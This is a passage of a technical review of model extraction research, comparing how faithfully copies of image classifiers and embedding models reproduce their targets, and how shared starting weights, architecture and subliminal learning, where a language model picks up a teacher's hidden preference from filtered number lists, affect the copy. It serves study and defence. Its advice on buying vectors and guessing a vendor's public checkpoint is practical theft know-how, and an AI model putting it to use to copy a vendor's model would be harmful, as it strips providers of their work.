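The two studies differ most obviously in their choice of pictures. Atli and colleagues sent general photographs from ImageNet, while the Vienna group sent pictures from CIFAR-10, from a similar collection called CINIC-10, or from an image generator prompted for the same ten kinds of object. With CINIC-10, the ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet still reached a fidelity of 88.49%. The type of output can't explain the disagreement, since the Vienna thief received less information per query.

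Picture size is another possible cause. Atli and colleagues list two sizes for traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 32 and 224 pixels across, and enlarged the pictures for the pretrained networks. The small targets therefore probably worked at 32 pixels while both copies worked at 224. *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of such a mismatch. When the target worked at 32 pixels, a copy that also worked at 32 kept 83 to 96% of the target's accuracy. A copy that worked at 224 kept only 31 to 59%, even on test pictures that had first been shrunk to 32. Text models have no direct equivalent of picture size. The nearest thing is the maximum input length, which embedding vendors publish.

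Lee and colleagues also compared architectures at a fixed image size. They used VGG16 and its larger version, VGG19, as both targets and copies. Copies with the same architecture as the target kept on average about 4.5 percentage points more of its accuracy than copies with the other VGG architecture. But copies that used ResNet-101, a stronger network from another family, equalled or beat the same-architecture copies in all four comparisons.

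The Vienna targets were also more accurate. Oliynyk and colleagues found that a more accurate target is easier to copy faithfully, because a thief learns the target's correct answers more easily than its mistakes. The small CIFAR-10 target in the 2019 study was right only 84.5% of the time, so it made more of the mistakes that are hard to copy.

With so many differences, the 2019 results don't show that training from scratch protects a model. A vendor would also need enough data to train a good network from scratch, and the Vienna ResNet-34 was less accurate when trained that way than when it started from ImageNet weights.

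### Architecture and starting weights

The Vienna experiments partly separate the effect of knowing a target's architecture from the effect of knowing its starting weights. When the thief and the target both use SimpleNet, their models share an architecture but not starting weights, because each is initialized randomly. Sharing an architecture brought no visible benefit on CIFAR-10. The thief's SimpleNet even copied the ResNet-34 trained from scratch with higher fidelity than it copied the target SimpleNet.

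The two ResNet-34 targets have the same architecture, but only the pretrained one shares its starting weights with the ResNet-34 thief. If sharing weights helps, this thief should have a bigger lead over the ResNet-18 thief when it copies the pretrained target. After 45,000 queries, its lead was 1.40 points against the pretrained target and 0.10 against the one trained from scratch, a difference of 1.30. With 1,000 to 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the difference was between 0.9 and 3.3 points. With CINIC-10 it was positive at four of the five query counts, and with the generated pictures it was erratic.

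There are theoretical reasons to expect shared weights to help a thief, and these results suggest that they do, but the benefit is small for a thief with plenty of relevant pictures. Shared weights also didn't always produce the better copy. After 1,000 queries, ResNet-18 copied the pretrained ResNet-34 better than another ResNet-34 did, probably because a smaller network can learn more from so few examples. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), which covers networks for data about connections, copies with far fewer weights than the target came close to its performance and sometimes beat it.

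Starting weights had the biggest effect with the generated pictures. A SimpleNet thief model trained on 45,000 of them reached a fidelity of 68.35% against the SimpleNet target and 68.34% against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, but only 51.01% against the pretrained ResNet-34, even though that target was the best of the three at recognising the generated pictures. The pretrained target had learned from ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10, and a thief model trained from scratch could not acquire that knowledge from generated pictures.

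From this, Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a thief should train in the same way as the vendor did. Their results support that advice for pretrained targets but contradict it for targets trained from scratch. A pretrained ResNet-34 copied both of those targets better than a SimpleNet did, whichever pictures the thief used. With generated pictures, the ResNet-34 copy reached 80.88% against the SimpleNet target, 12.5 points more than the SimpleNet copy. It also reached 76.38% against the pretrained target, so a thief could avoid most of the 17-point loss by downloading a public network.

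Earlier research provides less evidence on whether knowing the architecture helps than the number of papers suggests. Oliynyk and colleagues list 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers, 34 of which tested a copy with a different architecture from the target. But *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 such papers, notes that many don't report whether the copy was pretrained. The results of those papers therefore don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the starting weights.

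### Which mistakes the copy repeats

A copy can have high fidelity just by being right about the same easy pictures as the target. The target's mistakes are a stricter test, since a network that learned the task independently would have less reason to repeat them. The share of mistakes that a copy repeats is

$$\frac{\text{fidelity}-\text{share of pictures that both get right}}{1-\text{target's accuracy}}$$

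For the SimpleNet copy of SimpleNet this is (90.61 − 87.02) / (100 − 91.76), or 44%. The same calculation for the other Vienna copies, again with 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, gives:

| Thief | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 44% | 48% | 44% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 19% | 21% | 51% |

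The pretrained ResNet-34 copied SimpleNet with the highest overall fidelity but repeated only 19% of SimpleNet's mistakes. It corrected most of the others, which lowers its fidelity but makes it a better product.

The SimpleNet thief repeated nearly half of every target's mistakes, whether or not the architecture matched, probably because it is a weaker network and gets many of the same hard pictures wrong. The ResNet-34 thief repeated 51% of the mistakes of the target that shared its starting weights, compared with 21% for the target with the same architecture trained from scratch. Shared weights may explain part of this difference. But the pretrained target got only 286 of 10,000 pictures wrong, and these were probably the hardest ones, which any good network might get wrong in the same way.

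### Public backbones with a new last layer

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, argue that a strong public backbone makes a classifier easier to steal. They used two kinds of image network, Vision Transformers (ViTs) and the older ResNets. A copy built on the largest network, ViT-L/16 (about 303 million weights), matched the predictions of a ViT-L/16 target on 94.28% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but those of a ResNet-18 target on only 73.20%.

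Much of that difference comes from how they built the targets. They left each public backbone unchanged and trained only a new last layer. The ResNet-18 target built this way had an accuracy of 80.74%, and the ViT-L/16 target had 97.61%. When they trained all layers of the target, ResNet-18 rose to 96.54%, and the ViT-L/16 thief agreed with it on about 91% of pictures, the same as for a fully trained ViT-B/16. On Caltech-256, which has 256 kinds of object, the thief copied a fully trained ResNet-101 better than a fully trained ViT-B/16 (61.67% agreement compared with 56.98%). On Indoor-67, which has 67 kinds of room, the ViTs were still easier to copy.

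The paper also reports results for thieves with the same backbone as the target, which the table shows beside those for the ViT-L/16 thief. All targets here have an unchanged backbone and a new last layer, and each thief had 5,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. Each cell gives the agreement of the ViT-L/16 thief first, then that of the thief with the target's backbone.

| Target's backbone | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
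|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.2% / 69.4% | 40.2% / 41.9% | 46.2% / 25.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 77.9% / 72.4% | 39.6% / 45.2% | 52.4% / 44.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.6% / 65.5% | 44.7% / 42.7% | 44.8% / 34.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.4% / 75.5% | 36.7% / 39.8% | 56.8% / 38.3% |
| ViT-S/16 | 82.3% / 84.6% | 49.7% / 58.7% | 54.2% / 61.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.1% / 81.0% | 46.8% / 51.5% | 54.7% / 61.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.3% / 94.7% | 60.5% / 58.5% | 62.9% / 61.0% |

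Both numbers in the last row describe the same pairing, so the differences of up to 2 points show how much results vary between runs. The ViT-B/16 result on CIFAR-10 is not a fair comparison, because the target's accuracy is 94.12% in one set of results and 86.93% in the other.

For ViT-S/16, the matching thief did better on all three datasets, by 2 to 9 points, although the rival thief was 14 times as large. For ViT-B/16, the matching thief won on both datasets where the comparison is fair. An unchanged backbone makes this easy to explain. If *b*(*x*) is the output of the public backbone for picture *x*, the target and the thief compute

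$$\text{target: }\arg\max_k\,[V\,b(x)]_k\qquad\text{thief: }\arg\max_k\,[U\,b(x)]_k$$

where arg max picks the category *k* with the highest score. The backbone *b* is the same in both, so the thief only has to find a table *U* that gives the same labels as the vendor's table *V*. For a ViT-L/16 target with ten categories, *U* has 10,240 weights, a tiny fraction of the whole network.

For the ResNets, the matching thief lost on all four Caltech-256 targets, by 7 to 21 points, and on three of the four CIFAR-10 targets, but won on three of the four Indoor-67 targets. These results are harder to interpret because Raj and Varma describe the ResNet thieves as training all layers in their account of the method, but only the last layer in the caption for the matching results. If the thief trained all layers on a few thousand labels, it may have lost the advantage of the match.

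The ViT results suggest that vendors have good reason to hide a public backbone if they use it unchanged, as the companies in Fu and colleagues' experiment did, but embedding vendors usually fine-tune theirs.

Raj and Varma suggest that a vendor might have to choose between accuracy and protection. Judging by their fully trained CIFAR-10 targets, an older backbone would give little protection anyway.

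### From labels to vectors

A label that names one of ten categories carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of information, so the 45,000 labels in the Vienna experiments hold at most 150,000 bits. A vector of 3,072 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 49,000 bits, so all of those labels would fit into about three vectors. An embedding customer therefore learns far more from each query than a classifier customer does, even though many of a vector's digits are redundant.

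Richer outputs can help a thief a lot. When Atli and colleagues copied a classifier for 200 bird species, the copy was right 54.8% of the time if the thief saw all the probabilities, and 18.0% if the thief saw only labels. For a classifier of 43 traffic signs, the difference was less than one percentage point. Raj and Varma also say that encoders that return embeddings are highly vulnerable to theft because their outputs are so rich.

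A thief with more information should depend less on a good starting point. In the Vienna experiments, the pretrained ResNet-34 thief led the matching SimpleNet thief by 30 points after 1,000 queries, but by only 1.3 after 45,000. A thief who buys millions of vectors has much more to learn from than these thieves had, so the classifier results probably overstate how much knowing the backbone would help a competitor who wants only good standalone quality.

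But matching labels are weak evidence that two models produce the same vectors. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" whenever the first of two internal numbers is larger than the second. If the target's numbers for a text are (0.8, 0.6) and the copy's are (1, 0), both output "positive", although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.8. A copy could agree with the target on every label and still be useless for searching an index of the target's vectors.

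The classifier experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much knowing the backbone would help a customer who wants to reuse an existing index. Their closest measure is probably the success of tricks, which also depends on details of the target that its ordinary answers don't reveal. Matching the backbone improved that success much more than it improved accuracy. In the Waterloo experiment, too, the Cohere copy's clearest advantage was in searching the target's own index, though the backbone may not be the reason.

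## Starting from the same weights as the target

In the classifier experiments, a thief who started from the same pretrained weights as the vendor sometimes made a slightly closer copy. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If fine-tuning moved the target only a little from those weights, a small first training step can't take the thief further from the target's weights. A thief who knows only the architecture has no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers only that first step, and the benefit may be small when the target returns outputs as rich as embedding vectors.

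### The first training step

Put all the weights of a network in one list, θ, and its outputs for all of the thief's queries in another, *f*(θ). The vendor and the thief both start at θ₀. Fine-tuning adds a displacement *d*, so the target's weights are θ₀ + *d*. The thief can't see these weights but can see the outputs, and minimises half the squared difference:

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\|f(\theta)-f(\theta_0+d)\|^2$$

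Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives at θ₀. It has one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that weight. For a small *d*, the target's outputs are approximately *f*(θ₀) + *Jd*. Gradient descent with learning rate η then gives the thief's first step:

$$\Delta=\eta\,J^{\top}\big(f(\theta_0+d)-f(\theta_0)\big)\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,d$$

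The inner product of this step with *d* is positive if the step points partly towards the target's weights and negative if it points away from them. It equals

$$d\cdot\Delta\approx\eta\,d^{\top}J^{\top}J\,d=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the thief doesn't move away. If *Jd* is zero, the thief learns nothing about the fine-tuning from its queries and doesn't move. Otherwise it ends up closer to the target, provided the learning rate is low enough not to overshoot.

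The result also covers the cosine loss as long as *f* includes the scaling to length 1, because the cosine loss between vectors of that length is half their squared distance.

Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a more general version in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Zhang and Chen give the short form in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and stress that it covers only the first step.

### An example with two weights

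Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its API returns the product *ab*. The model also computes the sum *a* + *b*, which customers never see. The public starting weights are (1, 2), and the vendor's fine-tuning moves them to (1.1, 2.3). The product rises from 2 to 2.53 and the hidden sum from 3 to 3.4.

At (1, 2), the derivatives of *ab* are 2 with respect to *a* and 1 with respect to *b*, so *J* = (2, 1). With *d* = (0.1, 0.3), *Jd* is 0.5, close to the true change of 0.53. For a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts a step of 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1) = (0.1, 0.05). Its inner product with *d* is 0.01 + 0.015 = 0.025, which is 0.1 × 0.5².

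The table compares this thief with one that has the same architecture but starts from (−1, −2), where the product is also 2. The steps use the true difference of 0.53.

| | Thief from (1, 2) | Thief from (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | (0.106, 0.053) | (−0.106, −0.053) |
| Product (target: 2.53) | 2 → 2.27 | 2 → 2.27 |
| Hidden sum (target: 3.4) | 3 → 3.16 | −3 → −3.16 |
| Distance from the target's weights | 0.32 → 0.25 | 4.79 → 4.88 |

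An attacker who starts from the vendor's starting weights and one who starts from different weights improve equally at reproducing the output they can see, but only the first also improves at reproducing the hidden output.

### Why the start must be common and the displacement small

The second thief goes wrong because *J* depends on the weights as well as the architecture. Real networks are not linear. In a purely linear model, *J* would be the same everywhere and any starting point would do. One network can also have many equivalent sets of weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that reordering the neurons within a layer changes the weights but not the outputs. Two vendors could train the same architecture to do the same thing and end up with weights that don't correspond.

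Starting from the same weights isn't enough if fine-tuning has moved the target far from them. Suppose fine-tuning had taken the two-weight model from (1, 2) to (−1, −2.5), where the product is 2.5. The thief at (1, 2) would still increase both weights to raise the product, which would move it away from the target. The linear approximation fails here, since *Jd* is −8.5 but the product rises by 0.5.

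Heavy fine-tuning could have the same effect on a real model. Zhang and Chen's paper is mainly about quantum computing, but it includes a test on an ordinary network with 128 hidden units. Zhang and Chen trained the target at different learning rates, which moved it different distances from the common start. As the distance grew, the copy first improved, because the target had learned more and its outputs gave a clearer signal, but beyond some distance the copy got worse.

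The thief's queries also limit what it can learn from a shared start. In another experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it into a target that confused trousers with sandals. The thief started from the original network and saw only the target's digit scores for pictures of digits. With a very small ordinary network, the copy made the same confusion about 41% as often as the target. With convolutional networks, the usual kind for pictures, it almost never did. An embedding thief who buys only vectors of English web passages may likewise learn little about how fine-tuning changed the target's treatment of other inputs, such as computer code.

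### Early tests with random starting weights

Jagielski and colleagues tested how faithful a trained copy could be. They gave the attacker every advantage, including the target's training images, which showed ten kinds of clothing. They then controlled two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

| What the copy shared with the target | Agreement on test pictures | Agreement on pictures altered to trick the target |
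|---|---|---|
| starting weights and order | 93.7% | 73.6% |
| order only | 93.2% | 65.4% |
| starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% |
| neither | 93.4% | 67.1% |

Sharing the starting weights alone didn't help. Sharing both helped noticeably on the altered pictures, but small differences in how graphics cards do arithmetic still kept the copies from matching the target exactly. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that a trained copy could not exceed roughly 93.4% agreement with its target, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still cited that figure as the maximum reached in the Jagielski study. The Vienna group's best classifier copy agreed with its target on 96.84% of pictures, so 93.4% is not a general limit.

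In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of starting weights more directly. They copied a ResNet-20, a small image network that classified pictures into 100 kinds of object, into another ResNet-20. Copies that started from the target's own initial random weights agreed with it on 77.1% of test pictures, and copies that started from other random weights agreed on 77.2%.

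They then started the copy partway between random weights θᵣ and the target's finished weights θₜ:

$$\theta_s=\lambda\,\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

For λ up to 0.25, training led the copy to a different solution, and its predictions often differed from the target's even on the training pictures. At λ = 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Stanton and colleagues explain this with basins, regions of weights from which training leads to the same solution. A thief can reach the target's solution by starting in its basin, but will usually get stuck at a different one otherwise.

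These results fit the derivation. Training from random weights moves a network so far that knowing its starting point is little help in predicting where it ends up. No customer could start a copy at λ = 0.375, because that requires the finished weights. But a public pretrained network might be close enough to a vendor's fine-tuned version of it to lie in the same basin.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues found a more surprising effect of starting from the same weights. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

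According to Nature Asia, student models of a GPT-4.1 teacher model named its favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher's output was code instead of numbers. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started from different weights. Scientific American reports that the effect occurred only when the networks were very similar, such as separately fine-tuned versions of one base model.

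Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*: instructing a model to love an animal has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its activations, and a student trained on the outputs learns to add a similar vector. Another model represents concepts in different directions, so the vector that accounts for the teacher's numbers in one model doesn't account for them in the other. Blank and colleagues tested this with models from Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. Adding a model's own vector made it better at predicting number lists it had generated, but adding the Allen model's vector made that model worse at predicting lists from Alibaba's.

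Cloud and colleagues also ran a simpler test with handwritten digits. Each network has ten outputs, one for each digit, and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The target learns to recognise digits without any training on its extra outputs. The copy starts from the same random weights as the target did and learns to reproduce only the target's extra outputs on images of pure noise. It can then recognise some digits, even though its training included no images of them.

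In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the test 100 times with three extra outputs. The copies recognised 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give about 10%. The training steps pointed in a direction that helped digit recognition 78% of the time, but only very slightly (the average cosine similarity was 0.0075). When they removed the helpful part of each step, the copies matched the extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits. The tiny alignment that the derivation predicts for the first step therefore lasted through much of training and caused the copies to learn to recognise digits.

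In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), copies that began with the target's starting weights scored 75.2%. Control copies with different starting weights scored 9.5%, which is no better than guessing. Both used the same architecture, so knowing the architecture alone did not help in this test.

The digit test is an extreme case, because the thief sees only outputs that have nothing to do with the task. Both networks in the test start from the same random weights, a setup in which Stanton and colleagues found no benefit. The results may differ because the digit network trains for only a few passes through an easy dataset and so stays closer to its starting weights. A thief who sees the useful outputs can also learn the task directly from them, so starting from the same weights helps less.

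### Same design, different weights

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the possible causes by using Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. The developers of these families trained several versions of the same architecture with different random starting weights, different texts, or the same texts in a different order. Tang and colleagues trained students, under many different settings, on number lists generated by a teacher that had been fine-tuned to have a favourite animal.

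The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal, counting only those successful runs.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same pretrained weights | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
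| Pythia, different random start, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different random start and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same pretrained weights | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same random start, different texts | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different random start, same texts | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, different random start and texts | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

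Sharing the finished pretrained weights made by far the largest difference. Sharing only the architecture was not much better than sharing nothing, at least for Pythia. Starting pretraining from the same random weights helped the Pythia models somewhat but didn't help OLMo.

All the effects in the table were statistically significant, so shared weights are not strictly necessary. This contradicts Li and colleagues, who call a shared start a strict prerequisite, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that only networks with very similar starts develop the same internal structures. For number lists, however, a shared start is still a large advantage. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found something similar without a teacher. They changed a model's favourite animal by training it on random numbers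 with certain ones left out. The numbers that worked best differed even between models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random seeds.

Tang and colleagues got a different result when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Among small Pythia models with the same architecture, every student picked up some of the preference, whether or not it shared weights with the teacher, and sharing them gave no consistent advantage. In a wider test with 30 pairings of different models, the preference carried over in 26. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from a teacher built on the other model than from one built on its own base model.

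The probabilities probably reveal the preference more directly, since they include the probabilities of animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names sharply reduced the effect. An embedding vector is more like these probabilities than like a list of sampled numbers, because it directly shows how the target represents a text. A thief with millions of vectors may therefore gain little from starting from the same weights as the target.

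Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Many of the language model experiments used LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to this method. If that were right, the effect would hardly matter to a thief who trains the whole network, as the Waterloo group did. But Tang and colleagues also observed subliminal learning when they trained all the weights.

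### What a public checkpoint gives an embedding thief

If a vendor fine-tuned a public checkpoint (a saved set of weights), anyone who guesses which one can download the exact starting weights, θ₀. Knowing only the architecture isn't enough, and even the architecture and tokenizer together may not identify the checkpoint. For example, Google has published two versions of BERT large with the same architecture and lower-case vocabulary, but it trained them differently, so their weights differ.

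By this argument, a vendor that trained its own weights could publish the architecture and still prevent outsiders from starting from the same weights, but a vendor that fine-tuned a public checkpoint has to hide which one it used.

A correct guess of the base model may not give the thief all of the target's starting weights. The last layer of Google's embedding model started from random weights that only Google has. A thief who adds a new last layer to the right backbone starts that layer from different random weights, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply. The thief could reduce the problem by training only the new layer at first. If fine-tuning barely changed the backbone, a good fit would bring the new layer close to Google's. A model that returns the backbone's pooled vector without an extra layer would not have this protection.

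The size of *d* is the other unknown. Vendors fine-tune on millions of pairs, which could move the weights a long way. But Google averages the weights from several fine-tuning runs of its embedding model. Averaging normally ruins networks that have settled in different basins, so these runs probably ended in the same one. This hints that fine-tuning an embedding model doesn't scatter the weights very far, but it doesn't show that another model's public starting point lies in the same basin as the finished product.

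If starting from the target's weights helps, it should help most with texts unlike those the thief bought vectors for. The thief can use the purchased vectors to correct the copy's errors on similar texts, but on other texts the copy's accuracy depends on how its network generalises. A network that started from the vendor's weights is more likely to generalise as the target does. This would matter mostly to a customer who wants to search an existing index, the use in which the Waterloo group's Cohere copy had its clearest advantage.

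Li and colleagues ran the closest test on vectors. They gave a Qwen model with 7 billion weights a hidden preference for cats, then trained students from the same base model to match its internal vectors, which have 3,584 numbers. Students that were trained on only 500 of these numbers chose cats about 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the teacher and 3% for a model without the preference. Students trained on two to five numbers still chose cats 50 to 63% of the time. But Li and colleagues didn't test students with different starting weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shared start contributed.

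None of these experiments copied a text embedding model into the same architecture from both the target's starting weights and different ones. The Pythia models would suit this test. A researcher could fine-tune an embedding model from one version, then copy it twice using the same purchased vectors, starting once from that version and once from another with different weights. Repeating this with the two versions' roles reversed would cancel out any difference in their general quality. The researcher should then compare the copies on the target's own index and on kinds of text for which the thief bought no vectors.

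## Embedding models copied into a different architecture

A thief who doesn't have the target's starting weights can still train a network of a different design to reproduce the target's vectors. In published experiments on pictures and text, the choice of architecture usually changed the result by a few percentage points, and a larger network often made a better copy than one with the target's own design. Vendors use the same technique to shrink their own embedding models. Very little of this work includes a copy that started from the same pretrained weights as the target, so it shows that a mismatched copy can be good but not how much better a matched one would be.

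### Image encoders

In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied networks that turn pictures into vectors. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, training data or training method. They queried the target for the vectors of a few thousand ImageNet photographs, then trained a ResNet-34 with random starting weights to produce vectors close to the target's. They also trained it to give altered versions of each photograph, such as mirrored or grey ones, the vector that the target had given the original. This added training examples without adding queries.

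Liu and colleagues compared each target with its copy by training a small classifier on each model's vectors and measuring how many traffic signs it recognised. They tested seven target architectures, each trained on three image datasets, and the table gives averages over the datasets.

| Target's architecture | Accuracy with the target | Accuracy with the ResNet-34 copy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 77.6% | 76.8% |
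| ResNet-18 | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.2% | 46.1% |
| VGG19 | 24.3% | 33.6% |

Copies of the ResNet-34 targets lost 0.9 points and copies of the ResNet-18 targets lost 1.1, so matching the architecture made practically no difference.

The copies of the weaker targets were better than the originals but still poor. With 2,500 photographs, the copy of one VGG19 target scored 42%, while an encoder that learned from the same photographs without any target scored 71%. The quality of a copy evidently depended mostly on the target's vectors. The test is also easy to do well on without a target, since copying a good ResNet-18 target with the same photographs raised the score only from 71% to 79%.

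Liu and colleagues also copied a commercial model from Clarifai, which sells image vectors and has not disclosed its model's architecture. They bought 5,000 vectors for $16, and the copy's accuracy on four tasks was between 95% and 102% of the original's. Clarifai is the closest case to a vendor that follows the Waterloo group's advice, and its secrecy didn't prevent the copying. But the tasks were narrow (digits, clothes, house numbers and traffic signs), and nobody outside Clarifai could make a copy with the same architecture as the original for comparison.

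One of Liu and colleagues' results seems to contradict the choice of loss in the Waterloo experiment. Against one target, a copy trained with a cosine loss scored 59%, and one trained with the distance loss scored 75%. They attribute this to the lengths of the vectors, which the cosine ignores. Differences in length don't matter for OpenAI's text vectors, which all have length 1.

*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) kept the target's architecture fixed and varied the copy's. The targets were four ResNet-18 encoders, each trained with a different method. The researchers added a classifier to each encoder and measured how often the copy's classifier gave the same label as the target's. The table gives averages over the four targets.

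| Thief's architecture | Agreement with the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 85.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.0% | 81.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 81.6% | 82.3% |

The larger ResNets agreed with all four targets slightly more often than the matching ResNet-18 did. The two networks from other families agreed about three percentage points less often on average, and at most 6.5 points less with any single target. DenseNet-161 is large, so its lower score suggests that a related design helps a little. Copying was easy in all these cases because the copies used the same images that the target was trained on.

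The choice of loss mattered far more than the architecture. Sha and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which moves the copy's vector for a picture towards the target's vector for the same picture and away from the vectors of other pictures. The contrastive loss raised agreement with one target from 48% to 84% when the pictures came from a different collection.

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about architecture in *BESA*, which studied vendors that deliberately distort their vectors. They tried copying a VGG16 model and a ResNet-34 model into four architectures. Copies whose architecture differed from the target's succeeded as long as their networks were complex enough.

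Liu, Sha and their colleagues trained most of their targets from scratch, so those targets had no public starting weights. When the thief's model matched the target, the two shared only an architecture. The small differences therefore fit the earlier evidence that knowing the architecture alone helps a thief little, but they don't show how much matching pretrained weights would help.

### Sentence encoders

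Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to text in *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*. They needed as few as one query for every 40 examples in the target's training data. According to Tamber and colleagues, the targets were versions of TinyBERT, BERT base or RoBERTa large fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

In *Embedding Inference Attack*, the API might reveal the model's architecture family, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and possibly its pretraining data. The attacker then downloads a public checkpoint with the same architecture, or at least the same vector length, and trains it on sentence pairs from any open source. A vendor would hide its base model to withhold this information, so the study's low query count is a poor guide to how many queries an attacker without it would need.

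Tamber and colleagues also object that the targets were specialised and that the benchmark, SentEval, predates BERT. Their own experiment, in which they copied OpenAI's model into BERT, is better evidence about mismatched backbones because the target was a general commercial model that is probably unrelated to BERT.

### LEAF

The most detailed measurements come from distillation between open models, where researchers can compare the copy with the target directly. Vujanic and Rückstieß used LEAF to copy Snowflake's arctic-embed-m-v1.5 and Mixedbread's mxbai-embed-large-v1 into MiniLM, a small BERT-type network with six layers and 23 million weights.

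The training set had about 6.6 million texts, including web pages, news stories, definitions written by an AI model, and questions about shopping, medicine and trivia. Each copy went through the set 30 times, which took up to 100 hours on one A100 graphics card. The loss was the plain distance between the copy's vectors and the target's.

| | Copy of Snowflake's model | Copy of Mixedbread's model |
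|---|---|---|
| Target's weights | 109 million | 335 million |
| Copy's weights | 23 million | 23 million |
| Target's search score (nDCG@10) | 0.561 | 0.554 |
| Copy encodes queries and passages | 0.539 (96%) | 0.473 (85%) |
| Copy encodes queries only | 0.548 (98%) | 0.518 (94%) |

The two columns use different sets of search tasks. Vujanic and Rückstieß report that the second copy keeps 95.8% of the target's quality, but that is an average over seven kinds of task, including classification and clustering, and search quality fell much more. A network with a fourteenth as many weights as the target may be too small to search as well, whatever its starting point.

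The Snowflake copy scored 0.539, compared with 0.509 for a model of the same size that Snowflake had trained with the same data and method as the target. A competitor with a small network may therefore gain more from a vendor's vectors than from the vendor's training data.

On texts held back from training, the copy's vectors were on average about 0.3 away from the target's. For vectors of length 1, that is a cosine similarity of about 0.955, far higher than the 0.50 to 0.54 in the hobbyist's attempt on OpenAI's smaller model. MiniLM's internal vector has 384 numbers, half as many as the target's, so a difference in the number of dimensions doesn't rule out a close copy.

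The copy was worst on kinds of text missing from its training set. For a passage about a programming function, the distance rose to 0.56, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.84. The copy also did badly on Spanish passages and texts full of technical terms. A thief could reduce these errors by buying vectors for such texts.

Vujanic and Rückstieß also tested whether access to the target's internal states would help. They added each of three earlier distillation methods, which compare the internal states of the two networks, to the LEAF loss. Someone copying a model through an API could not use these methods, because they need the target's weights. After one pass through the data, the model trained with the LEAF loss alone scored 0.607 on a small search test, while those trained with an added method scored between 0.537 and 0.553. The extra information brought no visible benefit, though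 a single short run of each is weak evidence.

All three methods require both networks to use the same tokenizer, so the models in this test must have shared one, although LEAF itself doesn't require it. LEAF's main results therefore show that a copy can differ from its target in depth, width and weights, but not that it can come from an unrelated family. The Turkish model copied from a Qwen-based one is better evidence that it can.

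### Copying similarities instead of vectors

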